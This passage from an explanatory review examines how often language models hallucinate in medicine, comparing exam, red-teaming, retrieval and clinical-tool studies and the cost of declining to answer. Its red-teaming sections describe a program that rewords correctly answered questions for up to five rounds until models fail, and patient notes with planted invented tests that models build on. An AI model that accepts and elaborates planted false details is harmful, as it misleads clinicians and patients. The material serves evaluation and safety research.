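Some of the lowest hallucination rates come from ordinary clinical questions. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* reports a test in which reviewers graded five systems' advice on 50 cancer scenarios without knowing which system had written it. Hallucination rates ranged from 3.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 10.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are probably percentages of reviewers' individual ratings, since 3.3% of 50 answers is not a whole number but would be 5 of 150 ratings if three reviewers graded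 each answer.

Advice with few hallucinations could still be inadequate. The reviewers rated only 8.0% of o1-preview's responses completely comprehensive. HopeAI, another of the five systems, hallucinated slightly more often (5.3%), but the reviewers rated 32.7% of its responses completely comprehensive.

Exam questions have produced higher hallucination rates, even with newer models. In *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, Andrei, Giet and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 437 multiple-choice questions. They used the public web versions with default settings, as a student would. Each question had four to six options, any number of which could be correct, and models earned credit for each option they classified correctly.

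Two examiners then looked for hallucinations in the answers to 319 of the questions. They defined a hallucination as false or unsupported medical information from a model that had apparently understood the question. They did not count confusion over ambiguous or complex wording as hallucination.

| Range across the four models | French nurse anaesthetist exam, 100 questions | European anaesthesiology diploma, 219 questions |
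|---|---|---|
| Options classified correctly | 91% to 93% | 86% to 89% |
| Answers with a hallucination | 11% to 16% | 14.2% to 20.1% |
| Answers with confusion | 8% to 14% | 23.3% to 30.6% |

All four models scored above the diploma's pass mark, and their hallucination rates did not differ significantly. But the examiners reviewed only answers that had lost marks, so they would have missed a false explanation from a model that ticked every option correctly. The true share of answers with a false statement could be higher.

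The rates also depend on how often the examiners blamed the wording of the question. If no answer was classified as both hallucination and confusion, the two categories together made up between 38% and 49% of each model's diploma answers. Stricter examiners could have classified many of the confused answers as hallucinations. The two examiners reviewed the answers together and settled their differences by discussion, so we don't know how often they would have agreed independently.

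The exam questions were already public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having six leading models write 300 new questions in the style of American specialist exams. A search of public question sets found no near-copies of the new questions. The six models answered between 85.7% and 91.7% correctly, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain most of the high exam scores.

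The same six models also screened the questions, and a question was used only if at least four of them approved it. This probably made the exam easier for the models by removing questions whose official answer most of them disputed. On 90 of the questions, physicians scored 85.6% and the models 94.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The marking was also generous to the models, because the group got credit for a question if at least three of the six answered it correctly.

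Neither exam included the vague or mistaken questions that patients ask. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an older test of whether the references models cited supported their medical statements. Errors were more likely when the question came from a layperson. A model's exam score may therefore overstate how reliable its answers are for patients.

### General models and medical models

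Med-HALT (Pal et al., 2023) was an early attempt to test medical hallucination directly. Three of its seven tasks test reasoning: judging whether a suggested answer is right, identifying when none of the options is correct, and recognising a nonsensical question. In the other four, the model must give a PubMed paper's link from its title or abstract, or its title from its link or PubMed ID. MedHallu, a later test, measures whether a model can recognise hallucinated answers.

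In the updated version of their paper, Kim and colleagues compare 11 models on seven such tasks. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical models. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

These figures are a poor measure of how often a patient would get false advice. PubMed numbers are the sort of arbitrary fact that Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts models will get wrong, and a doctor would look them up. The scoring can also penalize a model for admitting it doesn't know. In the original version of the paper, a correct answer earned 1 point and anything else lost 0.25, so "I don't know" lost as many points as an invented title.

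#### What the gap says about more medical text

The medical models differed from the general ones in much more than their training text, so the gap of 25 percentage points doesn't prove that extra medical training makes hallucination worse. The original version tested PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, which developers had made by further training Meta's Llama models on medical papers or questions. The general models included o1-preview and Gemini 2.0, which were far stronger at general reasoning.

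A fairer comparison is between a medical model and the general model it came from. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* makes this comparison for the smallest MedGemma, with three physicians rating the answers to each question. They judged 15.4% of MedGemma's responses inaccurate, compared with 18.5% for Gemma 3, the general model of the same size. The red-teaming study described below also found that a larger MedGemma hallucinated less than Gemma 3.

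Additional medical training can increase hallucination if it is narrow. *MedVH* compared general models that interpret both images and text with similar models tuned on small medical datasets. The medical models did better on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more. For example, a model can learn more facts about chest X-rays but become worse at noticing when a question about one makes no sense.

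Further training on medical text seems to help a little when the starting model is good and the training is careful, but it doesn't make up for weak general abilities. The comparisons also can't show what would happen if a developer left medicine out of a general model's training, since all the leading models were trained on a great deal of medical text.

#### Reasoning errors

Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations in Kim and colleagues' study to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. If they are right, training on more textbooks would not have prevented most of these errors.

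The tasks may have influenced the result. In the original version, physicians judged answers on three tasks: putting the events of a case in order, interpreting laboratory results, and suggesting a diagnosis. The first task gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes about time. The physicians also agreed poorly on the type of each hallucination, so the split between reasoning and knowledge is less certain than a range of eight percentage points suggests.

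#### The survey

Kim and colleagues also surveyed people who use these tools. They report 70 complete responses, and say that 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. They call this a survey of clinicians, but the 75 participants listed in the paper's original version included 23 physicians, 29 medical researchers, 15 data scientists and 5 biomedical engineers.

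Neither percentage can be a share of exactly 70 people, so both must leave some respondents out. The original version offers a possible source for the second one. It asked how much impact hallucinations had, and 59 people answered:

| Impact | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Low | 22 |
| Moderate | 21 |
| High | 5 |
| Very high | 2 |

Fifty of the 59 respondents (84.7%) reported at least some impact, so the figure for harm may include 22 people who considered the impact low. When asked separately whether AI tools had an impact on patients' health, 21 said yes, 15 said no and 22 were unsure.

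The 91.8% figure is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often hallucinations occur. If 1% of answers contained a hallucination, someone who had read 200 answers would have an 87% chance of having seen at least one. Forty of the respondents used the tools daily. Respondents most often reported hallucinations in literature reviews (38 mentions), compared with 15 mentions for diagnosis and 13 for treatment recommendations. About 85% dealt with hallucinations by checking other sources.

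### Questions that older models failed

Safety researchers also look for questions that make a model fail, a practice called red-teaming. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way and reported a hallucination rate of 74%. It sorted faults into seven categories. The table applies these categories to invented answers about the man with abdominal pain.

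| Category | Invented example | Is there a false or unsupported statement? |
|---|---|---|
| False or outdated medical facts | "A normal white-cell count rules out appendicitis" | Yes, though outdated advice was once accepted |
| Wrong, misrepresented or invented references | A trial that never took place | Yes |
| Faulty medical reasoning | "Your pain has moved, so it can't be appendicitis" | Yes |
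| Neglecting, distorting or inventing context | Ignores the fever he mentioned | Not if the model only leaves something out |
| Harmful or unsafe recommendations | "See a doctor next week if it still hurts" | Not necessarily |
| Failure to follow instructions | Ten paragraphs when he asked for one | No |
| Other inaccuracies | Confuses biological sex with gender | Usually |

The classification is useful to developers because each fault needs a different fix, but it is a very broad measure of hallucination. It includes answers that ignore an instruction, which made up roughly 8% to 11% of all answers and can be accurate in every sentence. False or outdated facts were the most common fault, at 29% for closed models and 49% for open ones.

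The choice of questions raised the rate further. Pan and colleagues used 131 prompts that had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate every time. A newer model that hallucinated on two-thirds of them would still be an improvement over those two, and its rate on everyday questions could be far lower.

#### How 67% may have become 74%

The 74% rate is higher than the same paper's averages of 62.6% for nine closed models and 72.5% for six open ones, which combine to 66.6% for all 15. The difference may come from a correction for the judge's mistakes.

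The judge was a set of language models, with one assigned to each category and another coordinating them. On 260 answers that the team had already labelled, it caught 83.2% of the hallucinated ones, and its overall accuracy of 81.9% implies that it wrongly flagged about 19.4% of the sound ones. If *h* is the true hallucination rate, the judge should flag this share of answers:

0.832 × *h* + 0.194 × (1 − *h*)

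Setting this equal to 0.666 gives *h* = 0.74. Pan and colleagues describe using a correction of this kind for their confidence intervals, so they may have used it for the headline figure too. By the same calculation, a model that never hallucinated would still appear to do so in about a fifth of its answers, because the judge makes mistakes.

#### Attacks that continue until the model fails

Pan and colleagues tested for hallucinations with fixed prompts, and used dynamic red-teaming to test whether models kept to correct answers under pressure. In the dynamic test, an attacking program took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and altered them for up to five rounds. It could change a question to ask which treatment is *not* suitable, bury it in an irrelevant story or add a physiologically impossible detail. The models eventually gave a wrong answer to 94% of these questions.

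A result like this depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each altered question had a 40% chance of producing an error, five attempts would produce at least one error 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). The result therefore doesn't mean that 94% of a model's correct answers are lucky guesses. Repeated attempts are still a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, since an anxious patient may also rephrase a question several times.

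Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 misleading questions by hand for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. Each pairs a familiar pattern with a fact that makes the usual answer wrong. One describes a patient on a blood thinner, which normally suggests a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. When asked about taking blood pressure from an amputated limb, o1 suggested measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

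The best models, from 2024 and early 2025, answered about half the questions correctly, compared with 66% for physicians. Several medical models scored close to zero, well below the 20% expected from guessing. They produced off-topic text instead of choosing an option, which suggests that their medical training had not preserved the ability to follow a question. Models that scored highly on ordinary exams, where questions follow familiar patterns, did badly when a familiar pattern led to the wrong answer. Newer models may do much better.

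### Planted details

A question can also mislead a model by including something false. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, published in August 2025, Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 patient descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians checked the descriptions, each of which had a short and a long version with the same medical content. The researchers then gave them to six models and counted how often the answers elaborated on the invented detail.

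For the man with abdominal pain, an invented detail might be "his Calder index is 14", when no such index exists. A model fails if it replies that an index of 14 points to appendicitis, and passes if it replies that it doesn't recognise the index. A model that ignored the index would make no false statement, but the doctor would not learn that the note contained an error.

Models repeated or built on the invented detail in up to 83% of cases when they had no warning, according to Medical Economics (2025). Warning them in the prompt about possible false information reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's wording less random, did not significantly improve the results. Short descriptions were slightly more likely to produce a hallucination than long ones.

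The models' most probable answer often treated the invented detail as real. If these hallucinations had been occasional unlucky draws, lowering the temperature should have prevented many of them, because it makes the draw less random. This result fits how the models learn, because a patient's notes in the training text are rarely followed by a remark that one of the tests does not exist.

The rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, where nobody deliberately invents a test. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classifies the experiment as not mimicking the real world because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. Real notes contain errors, such as a misheard drug name or a result copied from another patient's file, but these usually involve real tests and plausible values, which could make them harder to spot than an invented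 index. An experiment that planted copying errors from real records would be more relevant to hospitals.

In 2026 the same researchers extended the work to false medical claims in clinical notes and social media posts. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of their paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions that the researchers attribute to differences in safety training. Models were generally better at detecting a fallacy when the prompt presented a claim with an explicit logical fallacy than when the prompt was neutral, though the effect varied between models.

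The table lists the main rates, with the kind of question and the fault that researchers counted. Kim and colleagues reported hallucination-free rates, so the table shows 100% minus their figures.

| Study | Questions | Counted as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* | Ordinary cancer scenarios | Invented or unsupported information | 3.3% to 10.0% |
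| Andrei and colleagues | Professional exams | False information in an answer that lost marks | 11% to 20.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Tests of reasoning and of PubMed details | Failing the task | 23.4% for general models, 48.7% for medical ones |
| Pan and colleagues | Prompts that older models always failed | Any of seven faults | 62.6% for closed models, 72.5% for open ones |
| Omar and colleagues | Cases with a planted falsehood | Building on the falsehood | Up to 83% |

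The hallucination rate rises as the questions become more adversarial, even though the second row includes some of the newest models and the first includes much older ones. The studies differ in too many other ways for the table to show how much of the rise is due to the questions. Because the rate varies so much between tests, no single percentage here can be taken as the hallucination rate of medical chatbots.

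### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures what a model does when it lacks an answer, which scores on tests that reward guessing don't show. Its test, AA-Omniscience, is a set of factual questions not limited to medicine. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

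*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. An October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models from the same few months differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that developers can influence this.

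The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", but it is not the share of answers that are false. Two invented models, each with 100 questions, show the difference:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| Model B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 12% |

Model A has three times Model B's rate on the firm's measure but gives half as many wrong answers to the same questions. Model B would give a patient more warning of gaps in its knowledge, which matters most for rare diseases and new drugs, where even a strong model has large gaps. Finding out whether a model that guesses about history or sport also guesses about drug doses would take a medical version of the test.

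### From a false statement to harm

Kim and colleagues had experts rate how dangerous the errors were, using a scale from no risk to catastrophic adapted from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The experts judged many of GPT-4o's errors about timelines and laboratory results to be of considerable or significant risk. These ratings are predictions of harm, and agreement among the experts was low.

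PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* describes a test in which models gave advice on patients' care. The models made severe errors in up to 22% of cases, and most of the potential harm came from omissions, which a count of false statements would miss. Similarly, o1-preview had the fewest hallucinations in the oncology test but seldom gave complete advice.

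Question-answering tests cannot show whether a false statement would harm anyone in actual care, because no patient receives treatment and no clinician has the chance to catch the mistake. For example, the false claim that a normal white-cell count rules out appendicitis would not harm the 28-year-old man, because his count is raised. Another patient with the same pain but a normal count might read it and stay at home until her appendix burst, or a nurse on the telephone might tell her to come in anyway. All the tests in the table would score the claim the same for both patients.

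## Experiments with remedies: retrieval, longer reasoning and declining to answer

The clearest way to test a remedy for hallucination is to give a model the same questions with and without the remedy. Researchers have done this for retrieval and, less directly, for longer reasoning. Comparisons between commercial products are harder to interpret because the products differ in much more than whether they use retrieval.

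### Where retrieval can fail

Suppose the man with suspected appendicitis asks a chatbot with retrieval which scan he should have first. Its developers have already cut a library of guidelines and papers into short passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then takes four steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Search. The system converts his question into numbers in the same way and fetches the passages with the closest match. It might fetch advice about children.
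2. Select. The model decides which passages to use. It might rely on the American radiologists' guideline and ignore the emergency surgeons' one.
3. Answer. The model writes a reply from the passages. If a passage says that ultrasound sometimes misses the appendix, the reply might say that it usually does.
4. Cite. The model attaches sources to its sentences. It might cite a guideline on scans for a claim about antibiotics.

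In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues measured how often each step fails. They gave 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of American licensing exams, to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval. For each question, the system fetched 16 passages from a library that included PubMed, textbooks and guidelines. Eighteen medical experts checked the passages and answers against a list of facts that a correct answer had to contain. The citation figures below are calculated from the paper's published percentages.

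| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Search | 22% of the passages were relevant. For 31% of questions, none were |
| Select | GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it cited were irrelevant |
| Answer | The share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error was 68% without retrieval and 62% with it |
| Cite | Nobody could trace about 1% of GPT-4o's references and 29% of Llama's |

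Only 15% of the passages the search returned for the exam-style questions were relevant, compared with 28% for the patients' questions. The exam questions contain a long history and many symptoms, any of which can bring up passages about something else. Adding patient details to a prompt can therefore make the search less accurate, even though it can also help the model answer.

The fall from 68% to 62% is a net loss of 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were true. This is weak evidence that retrieval does harm, but it shows that adding an ordinary search to a model is not enough to make its answers more accurate. GPT-4o's statements were true 95% of the time when it cited an irrelevant passage and 97% when it cited a relevant one, probably because it was answering from its training and adding a citation anyway. The figures for Llama, the weaker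 model, were 86% and 94%, so irrelevant passages lowered its accuracy more.

The team then tried two fixes. A filter trained on the experts' judgments removed irrelevant passages, and the system searched again using the model's first answer as the query. Together, these raised Llama's accuracy on one set of exam questions from 52.8% to 64.8%. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 percentage points on two difficult sets but nothing on three easier ones, where it was already right at least 86% of the time. The team tried six settings for the number of passages and these are the best results, so a hospital that had to choose one setting in advance should expect smaller gains.

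### The radiology experiment

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, tested a more elaborate kind of retrieval on 25 models, using 104 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. For each question, the system searched Radiopaedia, an online reference, separately for every answer option and rewrote its searches when necessary. It then compiled a report of the evidence for and against each option, which the model under test read before choosing.

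| Correct answers | No retrieval | One ordinary search | Multi-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 25 models | 67% | 69% | 75% |
| Mistral Large | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| o3 | 86% | 85% | 88% |

The average gain of eight points is very unlikely to be due to chance, though with 104 questions, the gain was statistically significant for only two of the 25 models when each was tested individually. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 changed little, but DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest models, gained ten points, so Wind and colleagues' conclusion that very large models changed little does not hold for all of them.

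A radiologist judged the retrieved evidence relevant for only 48 of the questions (46%), using a strict rule that excluded any report with incorrect or off-topic content. Most of the improvement came from these questions, on which mean accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. On the other 56, the published counts imply a rise from about 66% to 69%.

The models still made mistakes when they had relevant evidence. Wind and colleagues call these mistakes hallucinations and report an average rate of about 9%, but that is a share of all 104 questions. Among the 48 questions with relevant evidence, the models chose the wrong option about 19% of the time. o3 did so twice, and the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, did so 27 times.

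Retrieval also made some correct answers wrong. On average, models corrected their answers to 14% of the questions with multi-step retrieval, but their accuracy rose by only eight percentage points, so they must have switched from right to wrong on nearly 7% of the questions. Some of these answers might have changed if the researchers had just asked the same questions again.

The experiment probably overstates the ability of small models. GPT-4o-mini wrote the evidence reports and Mistral Large picked out the key concepts to search for, so the small model relied on the work of two stronger ones. The system also used the answer options to decide what to look up, whereas a clinician seeing a patient with abdominal pain has no list of four diagnoses that is sure to include the correct one.

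### Whether references exist and support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Chatbots without retrieval have often cited sources that don't exist. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, checkers could verify only 60 of 162 references from a GPT-4 chat tool.

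*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references in six short literature reviews. The share was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. This fits the theory that models invent more about subjects that rarely appear in their training text, although two reviews per condition are too few to establish it.

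Tools that take their references from a database rarely invent them. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for doctors, gave in response to 150 prompts, and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the sources supported the tool's claims. A busy doctor would also struggle to check this, because the tool gave an average of 33 citations per prompt.

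SourceCheckup is an automated system that splits an answer into individual statements and uses a language model to check each one against the sources cited for it. Stanford HAI reports that this model agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the system to check seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

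Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. Some questions probably led to a poor search, which left much of the answer unsupported.

A statement can be true even if its citation doesn't support it, as GPT-4o's 95% accuracy with irrelevant citations shows. But a reader can't confirm such a statement by following the link, and may assume that the paper supports it because the paper is real. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament* found that 23 of Gemini's 25 citations about knee injuries supported its statements. Of the other two, one did not support the claim, and for the other Gemini presented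 the paper's hypothesis as its finding. That paper's results agreed with the hypothesis, so the medical claim was still correct.

### Clinical tools against general chatbots

Makers of clinical tools say retrieval protects against the hallucinations of general chatbots. In a June 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested that claim by comparing OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on two 500-item public tests, MedQA and HealthBench. MedQA consists of exam questions, and HealthBench, which OpenAI created, scores answers to health conversations against criteria written with physicians.

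| | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Claude answered three more of the 500 MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence did. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but they depend on how language models graded the answers. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the journal's reviewers also objected that general models have trained on the answers to public tests.

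The researchers responded by adding 100 real questions that NYU physicians had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve clinicians graded the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians graded each answer. The general models beat the clinical tools on most individual questions as well as on average. The clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results.

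#### The makers' replies

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It complained about the public tests and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked for access to its system to power an in-house medical AI and been refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the authors disclosed their relevant interests. UpToDate's maker, Wolters Kluwer, called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study had no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer.

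The 100 physician questions were never public, so the complaint about models having trained on the answers does not apply to them. Two outside researchers told Spichak that the test on these questions was the most compelling part of the study. One, Marzyeh Ghassemi, also thought that clinicians' ratings would favour general models because of those models' more fluent writing. The physicians had also originally put these questions to GPT, so the questions may have suited general chatbots.

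Wolters Kluwer reports in *A measured approach to evaluating AI at the point of care* that its UpToDate Expert AI gave clinically aligned information for 99.9% of more than 15,000 criteria. The company wrote and ran the evaluation, so the figure deserves much less weight than an outside comparison.

#### A second comparison with the opposite result

In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) reports that three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The resulting study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. For each question, specialists in the relevant field saw two anonymous answers and chose the better one or called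 them equal.

On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer to its rival's more often than the reverse, by a margin of 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about even, and GPT-5.5 lost by 21 points. OpenEvidence's widest margin, 39 points, was on the quality of its sources. This is odd because physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations and could judge only whatever sources the text mentioned.

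OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but by a smaller margin.

The choice of questions may partly explain the opposite results. Palmer reports that the NYU physicians' questions were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. But Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and physicians preferred OpenEvidence on those too, by 14 points on accuracy, whereas it had trailed every general model on HealthBench in *Nature Medicine*. The grading method or the version of the tool must also matter.

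How researchers accessed the tools may also affect the scores. Oermann's team had to type every question into the clinical tools by hand, while Feng and colleagues used an API. A third study tested several clinical products both ways, and every product that could be compared scored lower when questions were entered by hand. The two rounds of testing took place at different times, so product updates could also explain the difference.

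#### Severe errors in specialist consultations

In that third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), earlier models made severe errors in up to 22% of cases. A July 2026 update added four clinical tools: OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. The 100 cases came from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated more than 4,000 possible actions for how much good or harm each would do, and a grading program checked which of them each system recommended.

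The clinical tools' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending an important test. The grading program often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

This is good evidence that clinical tools can give safer advice on such cases, but not that retrieval is the reason. A prompt that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse. The team suggests that the clinical tools already contain carefully written instructions for giving medical advice. Part of the clinical tools' lead may therefore come from instructions to give a complete plan, which anyone using a general chatbot can add. Feng and colleagues' study can't isolate the effect of retrieval either, because they switched on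 web search for all the general models.

### Why the right guideline does not supply local practice

A tool with retrieval could find the emergency surgeons' guideline and correct a chatbot's false claim that ultrasound has no role in assessing suspected appendicitis. But even a better search would not show how long the CT queue is tonight or whether a sonographer is free, because no guideline contains those facts.

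Retrieving the guideline could make a model worse at predicting what clinicians do. If most clinicians at a hospital start with ultrasound, a model that switches to CT after retrieving the American radiologists' guideline will match fewer of their decisions, even if real citations support every sentence of its answer.

A tool may also find a guideline from a region where conditions differ from the doctor's own. In a small test described in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, GPT-4o cited mostly European and North American guidelines. Doctors elsewhere may have different drugs in stock and face different patterns of antibiotic resistance.

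A hospital can fix part of the problem by adding its own protocols to the library and connecting the tool to live information on beds and scanners, but the tool would still lack unwritten mindlines like those at Lawndale.

Current tests of clinical tools reveal little about this gap. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues edited their cases so that the recommendations would apply beyond one institution, and had specialists from different hospitals review them. This makes the safety test fairer, but a tool could get a perfect score with no information about how any particular hospital works.

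### Longer reasoning and second opinions

The radiology experiment also allows a rough test of longer reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the same size, but R1 has extra training in reasoning at length. Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller version of R1 built on it form a second pair.

| Correct out of 104 | No retrieval | Multi-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 85 | 83 |
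| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (reasoning) | 81 | 83 |

The reasoning models did slightly better without retrieval and slightly worse with it. The differences were only two to six questions and could easily be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that the retrieval system had already broken the question into options and weighed the evidence for each, so a model trained to do this itself had less to gain. If so, adding the separate benefits of retrieval and longer reasoning would overstate their combined benefit.

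A model can also spend longer on a question by reviewing a draft answer. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues compared models that revised their own advice with teams in which one model revised or combined the work of others. Teams did not always do better than the best single model, and the gains depended on a strong final reviewer. Mixing models from different companies worked better than having a company's models review their own work. Models from different developers probably make partly different mistakes, and a model that omits a test from its draft is likely to omit it again when revising.

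### The cost of declining to answer

A model that declines to answer avoids false statements but also withholds true ones. On general questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by ten points under a rule that made it abstain when its two answers disagreed. In the radiology experiment, the models had to choose an option every time. If they had declined whenever the retrieved evidence was not relevant, they would have left 56 of the 104 questions unanswered, according to Wind and colleagues' counts.

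| | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 47 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 14 | 42 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 19 | 37 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 34 | 22 | 27 |

For GPT-5, the rule would have withheld about five right answers for each error avoided. If a right answer earns one point, the rule would raise its score only if the penalty for an error exceeded 5.2 points. A penalty that large might be reasonable for the dose of a dangerous drug, but not for most questions about a scan. For the smallest Qwen model, a penalty of 0.65 points would be enough. Declining to answer without good evidence suits weak models better than strong ones, which are often right without it.

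The rule would be harder to apply in a real system, which would have to assess the evidence itself instead of relying on a radiologist. GPT-4o would have done this poorly, since it cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones in the experiment by Kim, Sohn and colleagues. The radiology questions also offered a short list of options, so a guess was more likely to be right than it would be on an open question.

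Declining to answer can also harm patients. In the NOHARM cases, a plan to do nothing had the potential for severe harm 37% of the time, more than the advice of any model tested. That is the worst case for abstention, because a chatbot that replies "I don't know, ask a specialist" still gives useful advice. Declining does little harm if the patient can see a specialist the next day, but far more if the wait is three months.

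In July 2026, Palmer reports, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which gives each answer a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the studies behind it and the strength of their results. With a low grade, the tool could warn a doctor that the research is weak instead of declining to answer. The grade would not necessarily show that the tool had misread a strong study, because the study would still earn a high grade.

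## Randomised trials: what happens when people use the answers

When researchers test a model with questions or staged cases, they write out the facts for it and grade its reply. More can go wrong when people ask a chatbot about their own health or their patients, because they have to notice which facts matter, type them in, understand the reply and decide what to do. Suppose a model gives the right advice 90% of the time when it has all the facts, people supply the key facts 70% of the time, and they act correctly on right advice 80% of the time. If a failure at any step leads to a wrong decision, only about half of the decisions will be right (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50).

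People can also do better than the model, by rejecting bad advice or using facts it wasn't given. A randomised trial can show which effect is larger, which the model's own score can't. The trial assigns people at random to work with or without the model, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the model.

### Members of the public

According to *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* from heise online, health authorities around the world are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean and co-authors at the University of Oxford tested how well this might work. They preregistered the study, putting their plan on record before collecting the data.

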